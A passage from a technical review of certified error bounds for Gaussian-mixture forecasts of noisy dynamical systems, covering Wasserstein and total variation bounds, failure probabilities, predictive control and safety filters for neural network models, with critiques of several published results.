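We can recover the growth factors from these numbers. For the tanks, each unit of θ_w adds about 3.9 to the radius, which agrees with 1/(1 − L) for L = 0.747. For the pendulum network it adds about 20.9, slightly more than the number of steps. That implies a factor of about 1.004 per step, and the effect of the starting radius gives the same figure. After 20 steps, the pendulum's radius is approximately

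0.40 + 1.1θ₀ + 20.9θ_w,

where θ₀ is the starting radius and the 0.40 comes from quantization and compression.

The radius jumps from 0.610 to 2.488 because θ_w is ten times larger. The published version still attributes the jump to an exponential accumulation of θ_w, but with a factor so close to 1, the accumulation over 20 steps is almost exactly linear. Adams and colleagues also write that noise uncertainty largely determines the final radius. For the pendulum, this is true only at θ_w = 0.1, where noise uncertainty contributes 84 per cent, compared with 5 per cent at θ_w = 0.001.

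A noise radius of 0.1 is also an extreme assumption for this system, because the noise has a root mean square size of only 0.024. If the pendulum's noise were uniform in each coordinate instead of Gaussian, θ_w would be about 0.005 and would add 0.11 to the radius. A user with a reasonable noise model would gain more from better compression and quantization than from more data about the noise.

### The double spiral

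The radii for the double spiral follow 5θ_w closely, as a Lipschitz constant of 0.8 predicts. But the double spiral does not have a Lipschitz constant. Its map is

f(x) = A₁x if the first coordinate is at most 0, and f(x) = A₂x otherwise.

Both matrices multiply distances by 0.8, but they also rotate the state by 22.5 degrees in opposite directions. A₁ and A₂ therefore send a point (0, y) on the switching line to two points 0.61|y| apart. The states (0, −0.5) and (0.001, −0.5) are 0.001 apart before the step and about 0.31 apart after it. Adams and colleagues assume that f is piecewise Lipschitz continuous with a global Lipschitz constant below 1. This map is piecewise Lipschitz continuous but has no such global constant.

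The rule with L = 0.8 can give a false bound at the first step. The model of the starting state is a Gaussian centred at (0.1, −0.5), with standard deviation 0.032 in each coordinate. Suppose the true starting distribution is the same, except that the 6 per cent of probability nearest the switching line has been moved onto the line. This distribution is within 0.01 of the model. After one step, the two are about 0.045 apart, because f sends the moved probability to the other side. With θ₀ = θ_w = 0.01 and perfect quantization, the rule gives a radius of only 0.018.

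The published radii at step 20 seem to be valid for a different reason. Both matrices shrink the distance from the origin by a factor of exactly 0.8, with or without a jump. If the noise follows its model, then after 20 steps the true distribution and the mixture each have a root mean square distance of at most about 0.024 from the origin. They are therefore within 0.05 of each other. The smallest published radius is 0.054, so the published bounds hold at that step, but this short argument gives a tighter one.

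A sound treatment has to pay for the jump. If x and the location c are on opposite sides of the line, with A₁ acting on x, then

f(x) − f(c) = A₁(x − c) + (A₁ − A₂)c,

and the last term has length 0.61‖c‖. The same limit holds with the sides exchanged. For every x, then, ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ is at most 0.8‖x − c‖ + 0.61‖c‖. Taking root mean squares over the transport plan gives a valid law:

θₜ₊₁ = θ_w + 0.8(θₜ + θ_d) + 0.61rₜ,

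where rₜ is the root mean square distance of the locations from the origin. In the long run the jump adds about 0.07 to the radius. At the first step it adds 0.31, which is wasteful, since most states are too far from the line to cross it. For those locations a larger α is better than an allowance. A state 0.1 away from the line has to move at least 0.1 before it can jump, so the ratio of ‖f(x) − f(c)‖ to ‖x − c‖ stays finite. Locations very close to the line still need allowances.

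Any controller that switches between actions needs the same care. A network that picks the action with the highest score is usually not continuous, whereas a ReLU network is continuous and so has a Lipschitz constant even where its slope changes abruptly.

### Bounding several steps at once

Multiplying one-step constants can greatly overestimate how much the error grows, because it assumes that the worst stretching happens at every step and always in the same direction. For example, one step of the linear map with matrix rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 0.9) can stretch a distance by a factor of 1.18, so the product for 50 steps is more than 4,000. But 50 steps together shrink every distance to at most 0.14 of its original length, because the map stretches only one direction and then turns the result into a direction that it shrinks.

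Figueiredo and colleagues name the use of such compositions as a direction for further work. The law would become

θₜ = d₀Lₜ₋₁ + d₁Lₜ₋₂ + … + dₜ₋₁L₀,

for a known starting distribution and known noise. Here dᵢ is the new error when going from step i to step i + 1, and Lₖ is the Lipschitz constant of k steps together, under any fixed sequence of noise values (L₀ is 1). Each dᵢ concerns the current mixture, which is known exactly, so the sharper theorem for a known distribution applies at every step. The ball theorem is no longer necessary.

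For Mountain Car, a rough version of this calculation is possible by hand. In the matrix of slopes for one step, the absolute values are at most (1, 0.0075) in the first row and (1, 1) in the second. Multiplying 50 such matrices gives a stretching factor of at most about 370, compared with 10¹⁵ from doubling at every step. The resulting bound would still be too large to be useful on a square with a diagonal of 2.4, but the calculation shows that most of the growth in the original bound comes from the one-step constants rather than the car's dynamics.

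This is harder for a network, because twenty steps of the pendulum network form a composition with 40 hidden layers, and the slopes have to hold for all values of the noise that enters between steps. Relaxing so many layers could loosen the bound more than composing the steps tightens it. We also cannot skip the intermediate steps when propagating the mixture, because the distribution of the state two steps ahead, given the present state, is no longer Gaussian. A remedy that needs less computation is to change how we measure distance. If we count differences in the second coordinate of the linear example ten times as much, one step shrinks every distance to at most 0.93 of its length, and the ordinary one-step law has a fixed point. The weighted distance is never smaller than the usual one, so a bound on it also bounds the usual distance.

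Sampling avoids the composition. In *Learn-To-Propagate*, Figueiredo and colleagues plan motions for a tractor with a trailer, modelled by a neural network with a certified Lipschitz constant of 1.21. Over the roughly 90 steps of the task, that constant would multiply an initial radius by about 28 million. Their planner therefore restarts the bound at promising points in the plan. It simulates many trajectories up to such a point, with fresh samples of the starting state and the noise, and builds a new ambiguity ball from the states they reach. The new ball's radius does not depend on how much the old bound had grown.

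Given the same total number of search iterations, the planner found a certified plan in every run on all five benchmarks with these restarts, and found none without them. Computing the radius of a new ball took at most 0.12 seconds. A mixture forecast could also use restarts, although each one uses part of the failure probability that the stated confidence allows. Each simulated trajectory also needs a fresh noise sample for every step, so restarts late in a long forecast need the most data.

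## What the bounds say about the probability of failure

Many users of a forecast want to know how likely the system is to fail. Here U is the set of unsafe states, such as all positions inside an obstacle. At a given step, P is the true state distribution and Q is the mixture. A program can compute Q(U), the probability of failure under the mixture. Limits on the true probability P(U) then have to come from an error bound.

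### Failure at a single step

A total variation bound does this immediately. If the distance between P and Q is at most V, then

Q(U) − V ≤ P(U) ≤ Q(U) + V.

Q(U) is easy to compute when U has a simple shape. If U is the half-space a·x ≥ b, a mixture component with mean m and covariance Σ assigns it probability Φ((a·m − b)/√(aᵀΣa)), and Q(U) is the weighted sum of these probabilities. If U has a complicated shape, a program can cover it with boxes, which can only raise the upper limit.

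Figueiredo and colleagues tested these limits in 2024 on their bimodal linear system, with a region of the plane as the unsafe set. They compared Q(U) + V with the share of 10,000 simulated runs that were in the region at each step.

| Step | Certified upper limit (%) | Simulated (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
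| 4 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 21.5 | 18.4 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 42.1 | 38.0 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 25.6 | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

The gap grows steadily to 6.2 points, and V reaches 6.1 points at the last step. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from the error bound, and the mixture's estimates are accurate.

At step 6, the certificate gives a useful lower bound on the probability of failure as well as an upper bound. Because V is at most 6.1 percentage points, the true probability is at least 42.1 − 2 × 6.1, or about 30 per cent, so the system is dangerous at that step.

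At step 10, no simulated run was in the region, which gives 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below 0.03 per cent, but the certified limit is 200 times higher. That limit is never smaller than the total variation bound V, so certifying a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 requires V to be below 0.001. The polynomial system needed about 26,000 components to bring V down to 0.002 after a single step, even with a noise variance of 1.

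### Failure at any step

Each row of the table covers one step. The probability that a run enters the region at any point in the ten steps is at most the sum of the ten limits, but that sum is 115 per cent, so it gives no useful upper bound for the whole path. Even the simulated values only place this probability between 38.0 per cent, the largest of them, and 80.8 per cent, their sum.

The distributions at separate steps don't determine the probability that a run ever fails, even if they are exact. Suppose a system is unsafe with probability 0.01 at each of 100 steps. The probability of ever failing is 0.01 if the same 1 per cent of runs are unsafe at every step, but 0.63 if the steps are independent.

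Adding a "failed" state to the system makes the total variation theorem apply to whole paths. A run moves to this state permanently as soon as it enters U, so the probability of being in the failed state at step T is the probability that the original system entered U at any step up to T. The theorem holds for any transition kernel, so it also covers the modified system.

The algorithm hardly changes:

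1. Cut the cells so that each lies entirely inside or entirely outside U.
2. At every step, add the mixture's probability in U to a running total F.
3. Quantize only the probability outside U and carry it forward.

The probability of ever failing is at most F + V. The modified system's kernel merges all of U into a single point, which cannot increase a total variation distance, so no cell's contribution to V grows. With the same cells, split where necessary, the ten-step bound for the bimodal system would be F plus about 6 percentage points. Figueiredo and colleagues report only single-step bounds.

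This still applies only to the ten moments at which the model describes the system. Between two of those moments, a fast vehicle could pass through a thin obstacle.

### What a Wasserstein bound controls directly

If the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is at most W, and a function g of the state changes by at most L_g per unit of distance, then the average of g under P differs from its average under Q by at most L_g W. This follows from pairing states under the optimal transport plan. For example, the amount by which speed exceeds a limit has L_g = 1, so the error in its average is at most W.

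Quadratic costs get steeper farther from the target, so they need a separate argument. Prattis and colleagues bound the error in these costs by a product that includes the average squared distance from the target under the true distribution, which is unknown. But the triangle inequality bounds that average. If a is the root mean square distance from the target under the mixture, the error in the average squared distance is at most W(2a + W).

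For the step to x(2) in the running example, with cells of width 0.2 and zero as the target, a is 0.447 and W is 0.034. The true average of x(2)² is therefore within 0.032 of the mixture's value of 0.200. The true average is also 0.200, to three decimals.

Probabilities have no such guarantee, because a tiny displacement can move a state across the boundary of U. Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) mention that Wasserstein bounds also limit differences in probability, but refer to earlier work on robust optimization for the method.

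### Enlarging the unsafe set

If a true state lies in U, the mixture state paired with it is either near U or far from its partner. Let Uʳ be the set of all points within a distance r of U. For a Wasserstein bound W of order p,

P(U) ≤ Q(Uʳ) + (W/r)^p.

The last term comes from Markov's inequality and limits how much probability can have moved farther than r. A larger r reduces this term but brings more of the mixture into Uʳ, so a program should try several values of r and keep the smallest bound.

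The published bounds for the pendulum network of Adams and colleagues are too large for this to help much. The smallest radius after 20 steps is 0.355, at order 2, so r must be about 1.6 to bring the last term down to 0.05. If the coordinates are in radians and radians per second, a small bound on the failure probability would require almost all of the mixture to be at least 1.6 radians, about a quarter turn, from the unsafe angles.

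We can tighten the inequality by finding the distribution within W of the mixture that has the highest failure probability. To construct it, we move mass from the mixture into U, starting with the mass nearest to U, until the integral of (distance moved)^p over the moved mass reaches W^p. If the farthest mass we move starts at distance r from U, then P(U) is at most Q(Uʳ), with no additional term. When U is a half-space, computing this bound takes only one-dimensional integrals.

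Prattis and colleagues use a simpler formula for half-spaces. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The mixture's density in that direction is at most

q = 1/(s√(2π)),

the peak of a single component. To bring a probability Δ into U, the opponent has to empty a strip at least Δ/q wide. The average distance moved is then at least Δ²/(2q), so

Δ ≤ √(2qW).

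This matches the bound of Prattis and colleagues, who use it to guarantee that a controller keeps the state on the safe side of a boundary with a required probability.

Their W is a bound of order 2, but the formula needs only order 1. They replace one by the other, which is valid because the distance of order 1 is never larger, but gives away accuracy. With squared distances, emptying the strip costs at least Δ³/(3q²), and therefore

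Δ ≤ (3q²W²)^(1/3).

In the experiments, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0316. If W were 0.01, the square-root formula would bound the error in the failure probability by 0.50, and the cube-root formula would bound it by 0.36. Neither bound would be much use when the mixture has substantial mass near the boundary.

### Using the noise

Both formulas allow for any distribution within W of the mixture, including one that concentrates probability just inside U. The true distribution can't be concentrated this way, because its last step added Gaussian noise. The mixture received the same noise, which makes a much better conversion possible.

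Let W now be an upper bound on the distance between the two distributions just before the noise is added. The Wasserstein bounds for mixtures with known noise already bound this distance, so the value of W does not change.

1. Pair the points of the two distributions so that the average distance within a pair is at most W.
2. Suppose a pair is a distance d apart. After the noise, its two points become Gaussians with the same covariance. Their total variation distance is at most d/(s√(2π)), where s is the smallest standard deviation of the noise in any direction.
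3. Average over all pairs. The total variation distance between two mixtures is at most the average distance between their paired components.

The result is

TV(P, Q) ≤ W/(s√(2π)).

With W = 0.01 and s = 0.0316, this gives 0.13, and the bound holds for every event, not only half-spaces. For large W, erf(W/(2√2 s)) is a slightly smaller bound that never exceeds 1.

The advantage grows as the required accuracy increases. Prattis and colleagues ask for a failure probability of at most 0.01 at each step. Suppose the mixture's estimate is 0.005, which leaves 0.005 for the error. W must then be below 0.000001 with the square-root formula, 0.000016 with the cube-root formula, and 0.0004 with the conversion through the noise. In two dimensions, the quantization error falls like one over the square root of the number of locations, so a bound 400 times smaller would take about 160,000 times as many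 locations.

Madras and Sezer used the same idea to study how quickly a random process settles into its long-run behavior. They build on one-shot coupling, in which two copies of the process share their randomness until they are close and are then coupled in an attempt to make them equal in a single step. For one of their examples, the map x → 4Bx(1 − x) with random B, the total variation distance after a step is at most a constant times W^(a/(a+1)). Here W is the Wasserstein distance of order 1 before the step, and a > ½ is a parameter of the distribution of B. For a = 2 the exponent is 2/3. Additive Gaussian noise gives an exponent of 1 and an explicit constant.

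The conversion fails if the true noise is only known to lie in an ambiguity ball, as Adams and colleagues allow. The bound then needs an extra term for the total variation distance between the true noise and its model, which a Wasserstein ball does not limit. If the noise in the running example were uniform, this term would be about 0.20, although earlier noise affects the bound only through W. Enlarging U needs no extra term because the radius already covers the uncertainty about the noise.

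### Near and distant obstacles

For the single neuron with cells of width 0.02, the Wasserstein bound settles at 0.023, which converts to a total variation bound of about 0.09, while the direct bound keeps growing. But the best conversion depends on the location of the unsafe set U. The table gives upper limits on the long-run failure probability at a single step for three choices of U.

| Unsafe states | Mixture's own estimate | Through the noise | Nearest mass first, order 2 | Largest displacement |
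|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| x ≥ 0.5 | 0.0007 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| x ≥ 1 | below 10⁻⁸ | 0.09 | 0.002 | below 10⁻⁶ |

The limit based on the noise works well close to the boundary, where a small shift could carry a lot of the mixture's mass into U, but it adds 0.09 however far away U is. The limit based on the opponent's budget is better for distant sets, since moving probability a long way uses up the budget quickly. A program could compute both limits and keep the smaller one.

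The last column uses the largest possible displacement instead of an average. Every state between −1.3 and 1.3 is within 0.01 of its cell's location. Suppose an approximate copy of the system jumps to its cell's location before every step and receives the same noise as the true system. As long as the copy stays in that interval, a distance of at most e between the two becomes at most 0.8(e + 0.01) after the next step, so if they start from the same state, they are never more than 0.04 apart. The copy's distribution at each step is the mixture, so P(U) is at most the mixture's probability within 0.04 of U, plus the probability that the copy leaves the interval, which is less than 10⁻⁶.

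This is what happens in the earlier inequality as the order p becomes very large. The theorems allow any order, and an order higher than 2 is probably better for rare failures.

Because the two copies stay close at every step, the argument also covers whole paths. If the system starts at 0 and runs for 100 steps, the true state can reach 0.5 only if the approximate one reaches 0.46. At any single step, the probability of that is at most about 0.0017, so the probability that the true state reaches 0.5 during the run is at most about 0.17. By comparison, adding up the order-2 limits for 100 steps gives 2.7.

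This works so well because the neuron is contractive and every relevant cell is small. If the neuron's Lipschitz constant were above 1, the largest displacement would grow exponentially. The optimized grids have outer cells that extend to infinity, so a program would have to add the probability of entering them.

### Bounding the density instead

The method in *Physics-informed Learning for Orbital Uncertainty Propagation with Error Bounds* bounds the error in the density. Its first network produces a Gaussian mixture for every time t, and its second network estimates the error in that mixture. The bound B(t) is twice the largest absolute error that the second network estimates. By the triangle inequality, B(t) is valid if the second network's own error never exceeds that estimated maximum. A sufficient condition for this can be tested formally, but the experiments don't use the test because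 it depends on constants that are hard to estimate tightly in high dimensions.

If the bound holds, the probability of U differs from the mixture's estimate by at most B(t) times the volume of U. The method sharpens this by dividing the region of interest into cells and finding the smallest and largest density that each cell could have. A linear program then gives the highest probability of U that these ranges allow, with a total probability of at most 1. This maximum is the smaller of two values, so no solver is necessary. The first is the total probability of the cells that touch U when each is at its upper limit. The second is the probability that remains for those cells when every other cell is at its lower limit.

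This approach depends on the volume of U, so it is sensitive to the size of U and to the dimension. In a test with six orbital elements (numbers that describe an orbit), B(t) stayed below about 5 per cent of the peak density. For a Gaussian in six dimensions, an error of that size changes the probability of a box reaching one standard deviation to either side of the mean by at most 0.013, which is small compared with the box's probability of 0.10. For a box reaching three standard deviations to either side, the same calculation gives 9.4, which is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A density bound therefore suits small targets, such as the region around another satellite.

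Computing the event limits took 37 seconds per time point in six dimensions and 22 seconds in four, after hours of training. Like the limits in the hitting test, each applies to a single time point.

In the six-dimensional test, ordinary methods without error bounds gave similar estimates for the chosen event. But their total variation distance from the reference solution reached 9 to 10 per cent, so they must be wrong by that much for some other event. A good match on one unsafe set is therefore only weak evidence that a method will be accurate on another.

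### What a certificate depends on

All these limits apply to the model, not the real system. If engineers can show that the true function never differs from f by more than η, they can add η to the Wasserstein radius at every step. In the running example, η = 0.01 would raise the settled radius by 0.05. The total variation bound would grow by 0.04 at every step.

The noise must also follow its assumed distribution, or at least one in the ambiguity ball, and it must be independent from one step to the next. The ball does not relax the independence requirement. Suppose the neuron's noise is drawn once from the usual normal distribution and then repeated forever. The noise has the right distribution at each step, but the state settles at 0.5 or above with a probability of 0.096, compared with the limit of 0.002 in the last column of the table. A steady wind or a badly calibrated sensor could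 have this effect.

Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but programs round their results. In double precision, each rounding error is about 10⁻¹⁶ of the number being rounded, which hardly matters for a bound of 0.06. Prattis and colleagues use PyTorch, a machine learning library that works in single precision by default, with relative rounding errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. At that precision, adding 100,000 weights one after another could give a total that is wrong by 0.006 in the worst case. A program can avoid this problem by rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down.

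Programming mistakes can cause larger errors than rounding. The misplaced compression error made the reported radii for the water tanks about 0.1 too small. Simulating the same model is a quick check for such mistakes, because if a simulated failure rate lies outside its certified limits by more than sampling error can explain, the program or the proof must be wrong. The check is weaker when the limits are loose, since the simulated rate can stay within a bound that is ten times too large even if there is a serious mistake.

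## Using the mixtures inside a controller

All the bounds so far assume a fixed controller. Forecast errors do more harm when the controller uses the mixture to choose its actions. An optimizer that compares many plans tends to pick one whose risk the mixture underestimates, because such a plan scores well on the objective and appears safe. The error bound therefore has to hold for every plan the optimizer might choose.

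### Planning against a mixture

In model predictive control, the controller measures the state at each time step, plans its inputs for the next N steps, and applies only the first. Weissel, Huber and Hanebeck proposed an early version with mixture predictions in *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control based on Gaussian Mixture Approximations*. In August 2026, Prattis and colleagues published a controller that adds a Wasserstein error bound.

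Its plan minimizes an expected cost subject to chance constraints, which are conditions that each predicted state must meet with a required probability, such as 99 per cent. Both have simple formulas when every component has the covariance Σ of the noise:

- For a quadratic cost with matrix Q, a component's expected cost is the cost at its mean plus tr(QΣ). The plan cannot change the second term, so the controller evaluates the cost only at the means.
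- For an affine constraint a·x ≤ b, the unsafe states form a half-space, so the half-space formula from the previous section gives the mixture's failure probability.

If a constraint is curved, the controller replaces it with its tangent at each mean, and the formula is only approximate.

The locations have to move as the plan changes. The controller puts a grid around each peak of the mixture and lets the solver move the peaks, but it keeps the grid shapes and all the weights from the previous plan. Prattis and colleagues write that this affects their results only by enlarging the error radius. But their theorem relies on the radius shrinking to zero as the number of components grows, and the enlarged radius need not do so. If the new plan sends more probability to the left of an obstacle than the old plan did, the old weights are wrong however fine the grid is. Recomputing the mixture for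 the final plan would reveal the error.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem assumes quadratic costs, affine constraints and dynamics with a finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the true constraint allows a failure probability of ε at each step, and the controller plans with a stricter limit ε̄. With enough components, every plan that meets the stricter limit under the mixture also meets the original limit under the true distribution. There are enough when the Wasserstein bound at each step is at most

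√(π/2) · s · (ε − ε̄)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the noise perpendicular to the boundary. This condition follows from the square-root formula for half-spaces.

The theorem also bounds the chosen plan's extra cost over the best plan by a sum proportional to the Wasserstein errors. This bound is wrong as stated because it omits the cost added by the stricter limit. Suppose the running example has an input u, so that x(1) = 0.8 tanh(x(0)) + u + w. The cost is x(1)², and x(1) ≥ 0 must hold with probability 99 per cent. The best plan gives x(1) a mean of 0.233. A controller that plans for 99.5 per cent chooses 0.258, which raises the expected cost from 0.064 to 0.076. The mixture is exact after one step, so the theorem would allow no increase. Its proof treats the best plan as if it also met the stricter limit, which it does not here. The extra cost normally disappears as ε̄ approaches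 ε, so the chosen plan should still approach the best one.

### Why replanning matters

The theorem applies to an open-loop plan, which runs to its end unchanged. Prattis and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee safety or stability once the controller replans at every step. It also does not guarantee that the controller will always find a plan that satisfies the constraints.

In the running example, the controller can reach a state from which no plan is safe enough. Suppose u can be at most 0.1 and the controller looks one step ahead. Keeping the next state above zero with probability 99 per cent requires 0.8 tanh(x) + u ≥ 0.233, which is impossible if x is below 0.167. But if the previous plan gave the state a mean of 0.233, the state lands below 0.167 about a quarter of the time. A longer horizon helps, but Gaussian noise can always push the state somewhere that leaves no safe enough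 plan.

*Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) describes the same problem for stochastic predictive control in general. In practice, programs often soften the constraints, that is, they allow violations but penalize them heavily instead of stopping. Prattis and colleagues do this in their experiments.

### Two benchmarks

The double vortex is a two-dimensional system with two elliptical obstacles and different dynamics on either side of a line. Near the middle of the line, the flow pushes states away from it on both sides, so a cloud of states that straddles the line can split in two even if the noise distribution has one peak. The planar robot is a Dubins car that has to drive as close as possible to a line without crossing it.

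Prattis and colleagues ran each system with one-peaked and two-peaked noise, using the same 20 noise realizations for every controller. Their controller used three locations per step. They compared it with one that ignores the noise, one that predicts a single Gaussian, and one that plans against 20 sampled scenarios. Each cell below gives the average cost of the runs without violations, then the largest violation in each run, averaged over all runs.

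| System and noise | Noise ignored | Single Gaussian | 20 scenarios | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double vortex, one peak | none valid / 0.75 | 46.6 / 0 | 29.8 / 0.12 | 29.6 / 0 |
| Double vortex, two peaks | none valid / 0.67 | 48.1 / 0.29 | 42.6 / 0.17 | 44.9 / 0 |
| Planar robot, one peak | none valid / 0.06 | 79.9 / 0 | 80.8 / 0.10 | 80.0 / 0 |
| Planar robot, two peaks | none valid / 0.16 | 92.0 / 0 | none valid / 0.16 | 86.8 / 0.07 |

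The double vortex example gives the strongest support for using mixtures. With single-peaked noise, the Gaussian controller takes a long detour into the other half of the plane, while the mixture controller stays on the side where the objective is lower, without a violation. However, the theorem doesn't apply to this example. Prattis and colleagues note that the obstacles are not affine. The dynamics also jump at the dividing line, so they have no Lipschitz constant. From 20 safe runs, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 14 per cent.

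For the robot with one-peaked noise, the mixture has no advantage over a single Gaussian and takes almost six times as long to compute. With two-peaked noise, the mixture controller needs on average 249 milliseconds per decision for the vortex, which has a time step of 100 milliseconds, and 483 milliseconds for the robot, which has a time step of 300. It therefore could not yet run in real time on the laptop processor used.

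The robot's violations with two-peaked noise are the most informative result, because the robot's constraint is affine. Prattis and colleagues blame the open-loop nature of the theorem and perhaps too few locations. The number of locations can't be the direct cause, because the first predicted step starts from a measured state and involves no quantization, so its failure probability is exact. If the solver had met the constraint at every step, violations would be rare and typically about 0.01. The reported average is 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.18, which would fit two or three runs that went about half a unit too far. A plan that meets the constraint cannot take the robot that far past the line in one step. Most likely, the robot reached states from which no plan was safe enough, and the softened constraint let it continue.

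The Gaussian controller probably avoided this by accident. The robot's noise shifts it by about −0.1 with probability 0.8 and by about 0.4 otherwise. A Gaussian with the same variance has a standard deviation of 0.20, so the controller keeps the next state's mean 0.47 away from the line. The correct distance for 99 per cent is 0.17. The extra margin leaves the robot room to recover, which it lacks when the controller uses the more accurate forecast.

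### What three locations can certify

In both benchmarks, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0316 around each peak. At this noise level, tightening a 99 per cent constraint to 99.5 per cent is enough to cover the Wasserstein error of 0.000001 calculated in the previous section.

In one dimension, approximating a Gaussian of this width with the best three points gives an error of 0.014. In the plane, a grid of three points can divide only one axis, and the error is 0.035. For the three-dimensional robot, the error is 0.047. So even if the dynamics don't stretch distances, the bound at the second predicted step is about 35,000 times too large for the vortex and 47,000 times too large for the robot.

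With an error of 0.035, the theorem's formula allows the failure probability to be wrong by up to 0.93. The conversion through the noise reduces this to 0.41, which is still too large for a 99 per cent constraint. Certifying the second step in the plane would take a grid of about 5.5 billion locations with the theorem's formula, or 35,000 with the conversion through the noise.

The actual errors may be far smaller, as they were in the running example. But Prattis and colleagues report neither an error radius nor a tightened limit for their experiments, so the only evidence for safety comes from the simulated runs.

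### Guarantees that survive replanning

Köhler and Zeilinger keep a plan available by applying the safety constraints to a forecast from the initial state, rather than from the latest measurement. The forecast includes the inputs applied so far. Their controller measures the new state at every step but uses it only to lower the expected cost. New measurements therefore don't change the constraints, and the rest of the old plan always satisfies them.

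A certified mixture can't be used directly as that forecast, because it describes the state under inputs fixed in advance, while a controller that replans chooses inputs that depend on earlier noise. If the controller tends to steer left after gusts to the left, then in the runs where it steered left, the state lies further left than the mixture for those inputs predicts. Köhler and Zeilinger therefore require sets that contain the state with the specified probability under any such controller.

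Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, compare the system with a noise-free copy that receives the same inputs. The distance between the two therefore depends only on the noise and on the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics for a fixed input. If the copy stays far enough from every obstacle, the system avoids them all for the whole run with the required probability.

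For the neuron with an added input, their formula gives a distance of 0.82 for 100 steps at 99 per cent. That is about five times the standard deviation of the state. A mixture could justify a smaller distance, but 0.82 holds however the controller reacts. *Stochastic MPC for Finite Gaussian Mixture Disturbances with Guarantees* (2024) provides guarantees under mixture noise, but only for linear systems.

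### Trained controllers and learned models

No published experiment seems to have tested certified mixtures on a trained neural controller in closed loop. The pendulum network of Adams and colleagues comes closest, but it only imitates a pendulum, and no controller uses its forecast to choose actions. At that network's noise level, the theorem of Prattis and colleagues would require a radius of about 0.0000003 for a constraint on the first coordinate, which is about a million times smaller than the best radius reported after 20 steps.

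Adams and colleagues also tested a switched system with an existing strategy that steers it around obstacles. They used their bounds to prove that the mean state enters no obstacle before it reaches the target. This gives little assurance against collisions, since the mean can pass safely while part of the distribution hits an obstacle. The planner in *Learn-To-Propagate* does choose actions for a neural model, but it uses weighted points instead of mixtures.

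*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) already handles this kind of problem without forecasting the state distribution. It uses a network that models a pendulum together with its neural controller, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The pendulum must stay within 12 degrees of its reference angle. A barrier function B gives every state a nonnegative number that is at least 1 wherever the state is unsafe. If the expected value of B rises by at most c per step, the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point within T steps is at most B(x(0)) + cT. The same pendulum would be a good first test for certified mixtures.

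Barrier functions are also difficult to use with neural networks. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022), the certified probability of safety tended to fall as the networks got deeper. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains networks to serve as certificates, including one for a pendulum with a pre-trained controller. Ordinary training never produced a valid certificate in its case studies, so the method has to enforce the certificate conditions explicitly.

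*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) bounds how far a neural network controller's action can differ from that of a predictive controller designed to tolerate errors of that size. The predictive controller's safety guarantee therefore also holds for the network.

### Safety filters for neural ensembles

A safety filter checks the actions of a learning controller and changes them only when necessary. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) builds one around an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts the next state's mean and variance. At every step, the filter looks for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the controller proposed.

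The filter encloses the possible states in an ellipsoid at each future step, adding an allowance for the error of linearizing the networks. It also avoids regions where the networks disagree, because disagreement suggests a lack of data. In one dimension, its measure of certainty is

noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks' means).

With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.05, the measure is 0.8. It can't detect an error that all the networks share, so the theorem has to assume that their bias is negligible wherever the measure is high enough.

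The theorem also assumes bounded noise, so Gaussian noise has to be truncated. A ball that excludes 1 in 10,000 samples has a radius of 4.3 standard deviations in two dimensions and 6.3 in twelve.

Unlike Prattis and colleagues, Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that a safe plan still exists each time the controller replans. But they assume that the ellipsoids computed after a new measurement are never larger than the ones already planned, which is a large part of what has to be proved.

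In a cart-pole test, the ellipsoids contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories. For learning experiments on a pendulum, the cart-pole and a 12-dimensional drone, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the filter and acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds. The simplified filter still reduced failures compared with an earlier ensemble filter, without lowering the controller's performance. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also encloses a learned network's predictions in sets, but sizes them with conformal prediction, which calibrates error intervals on data.

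Sets and mixtures represent two-peaked noise very differently. Each network in the ensemble predicts one Gaussian, so the planar robot's noise would appear as a single peak with a standard deviation of 0.20. The ellipsoid would have to cover that peak, including the nearly empty gap between the two true peaks, so the filter would reject any plan in which an obstacle lies in the gap.
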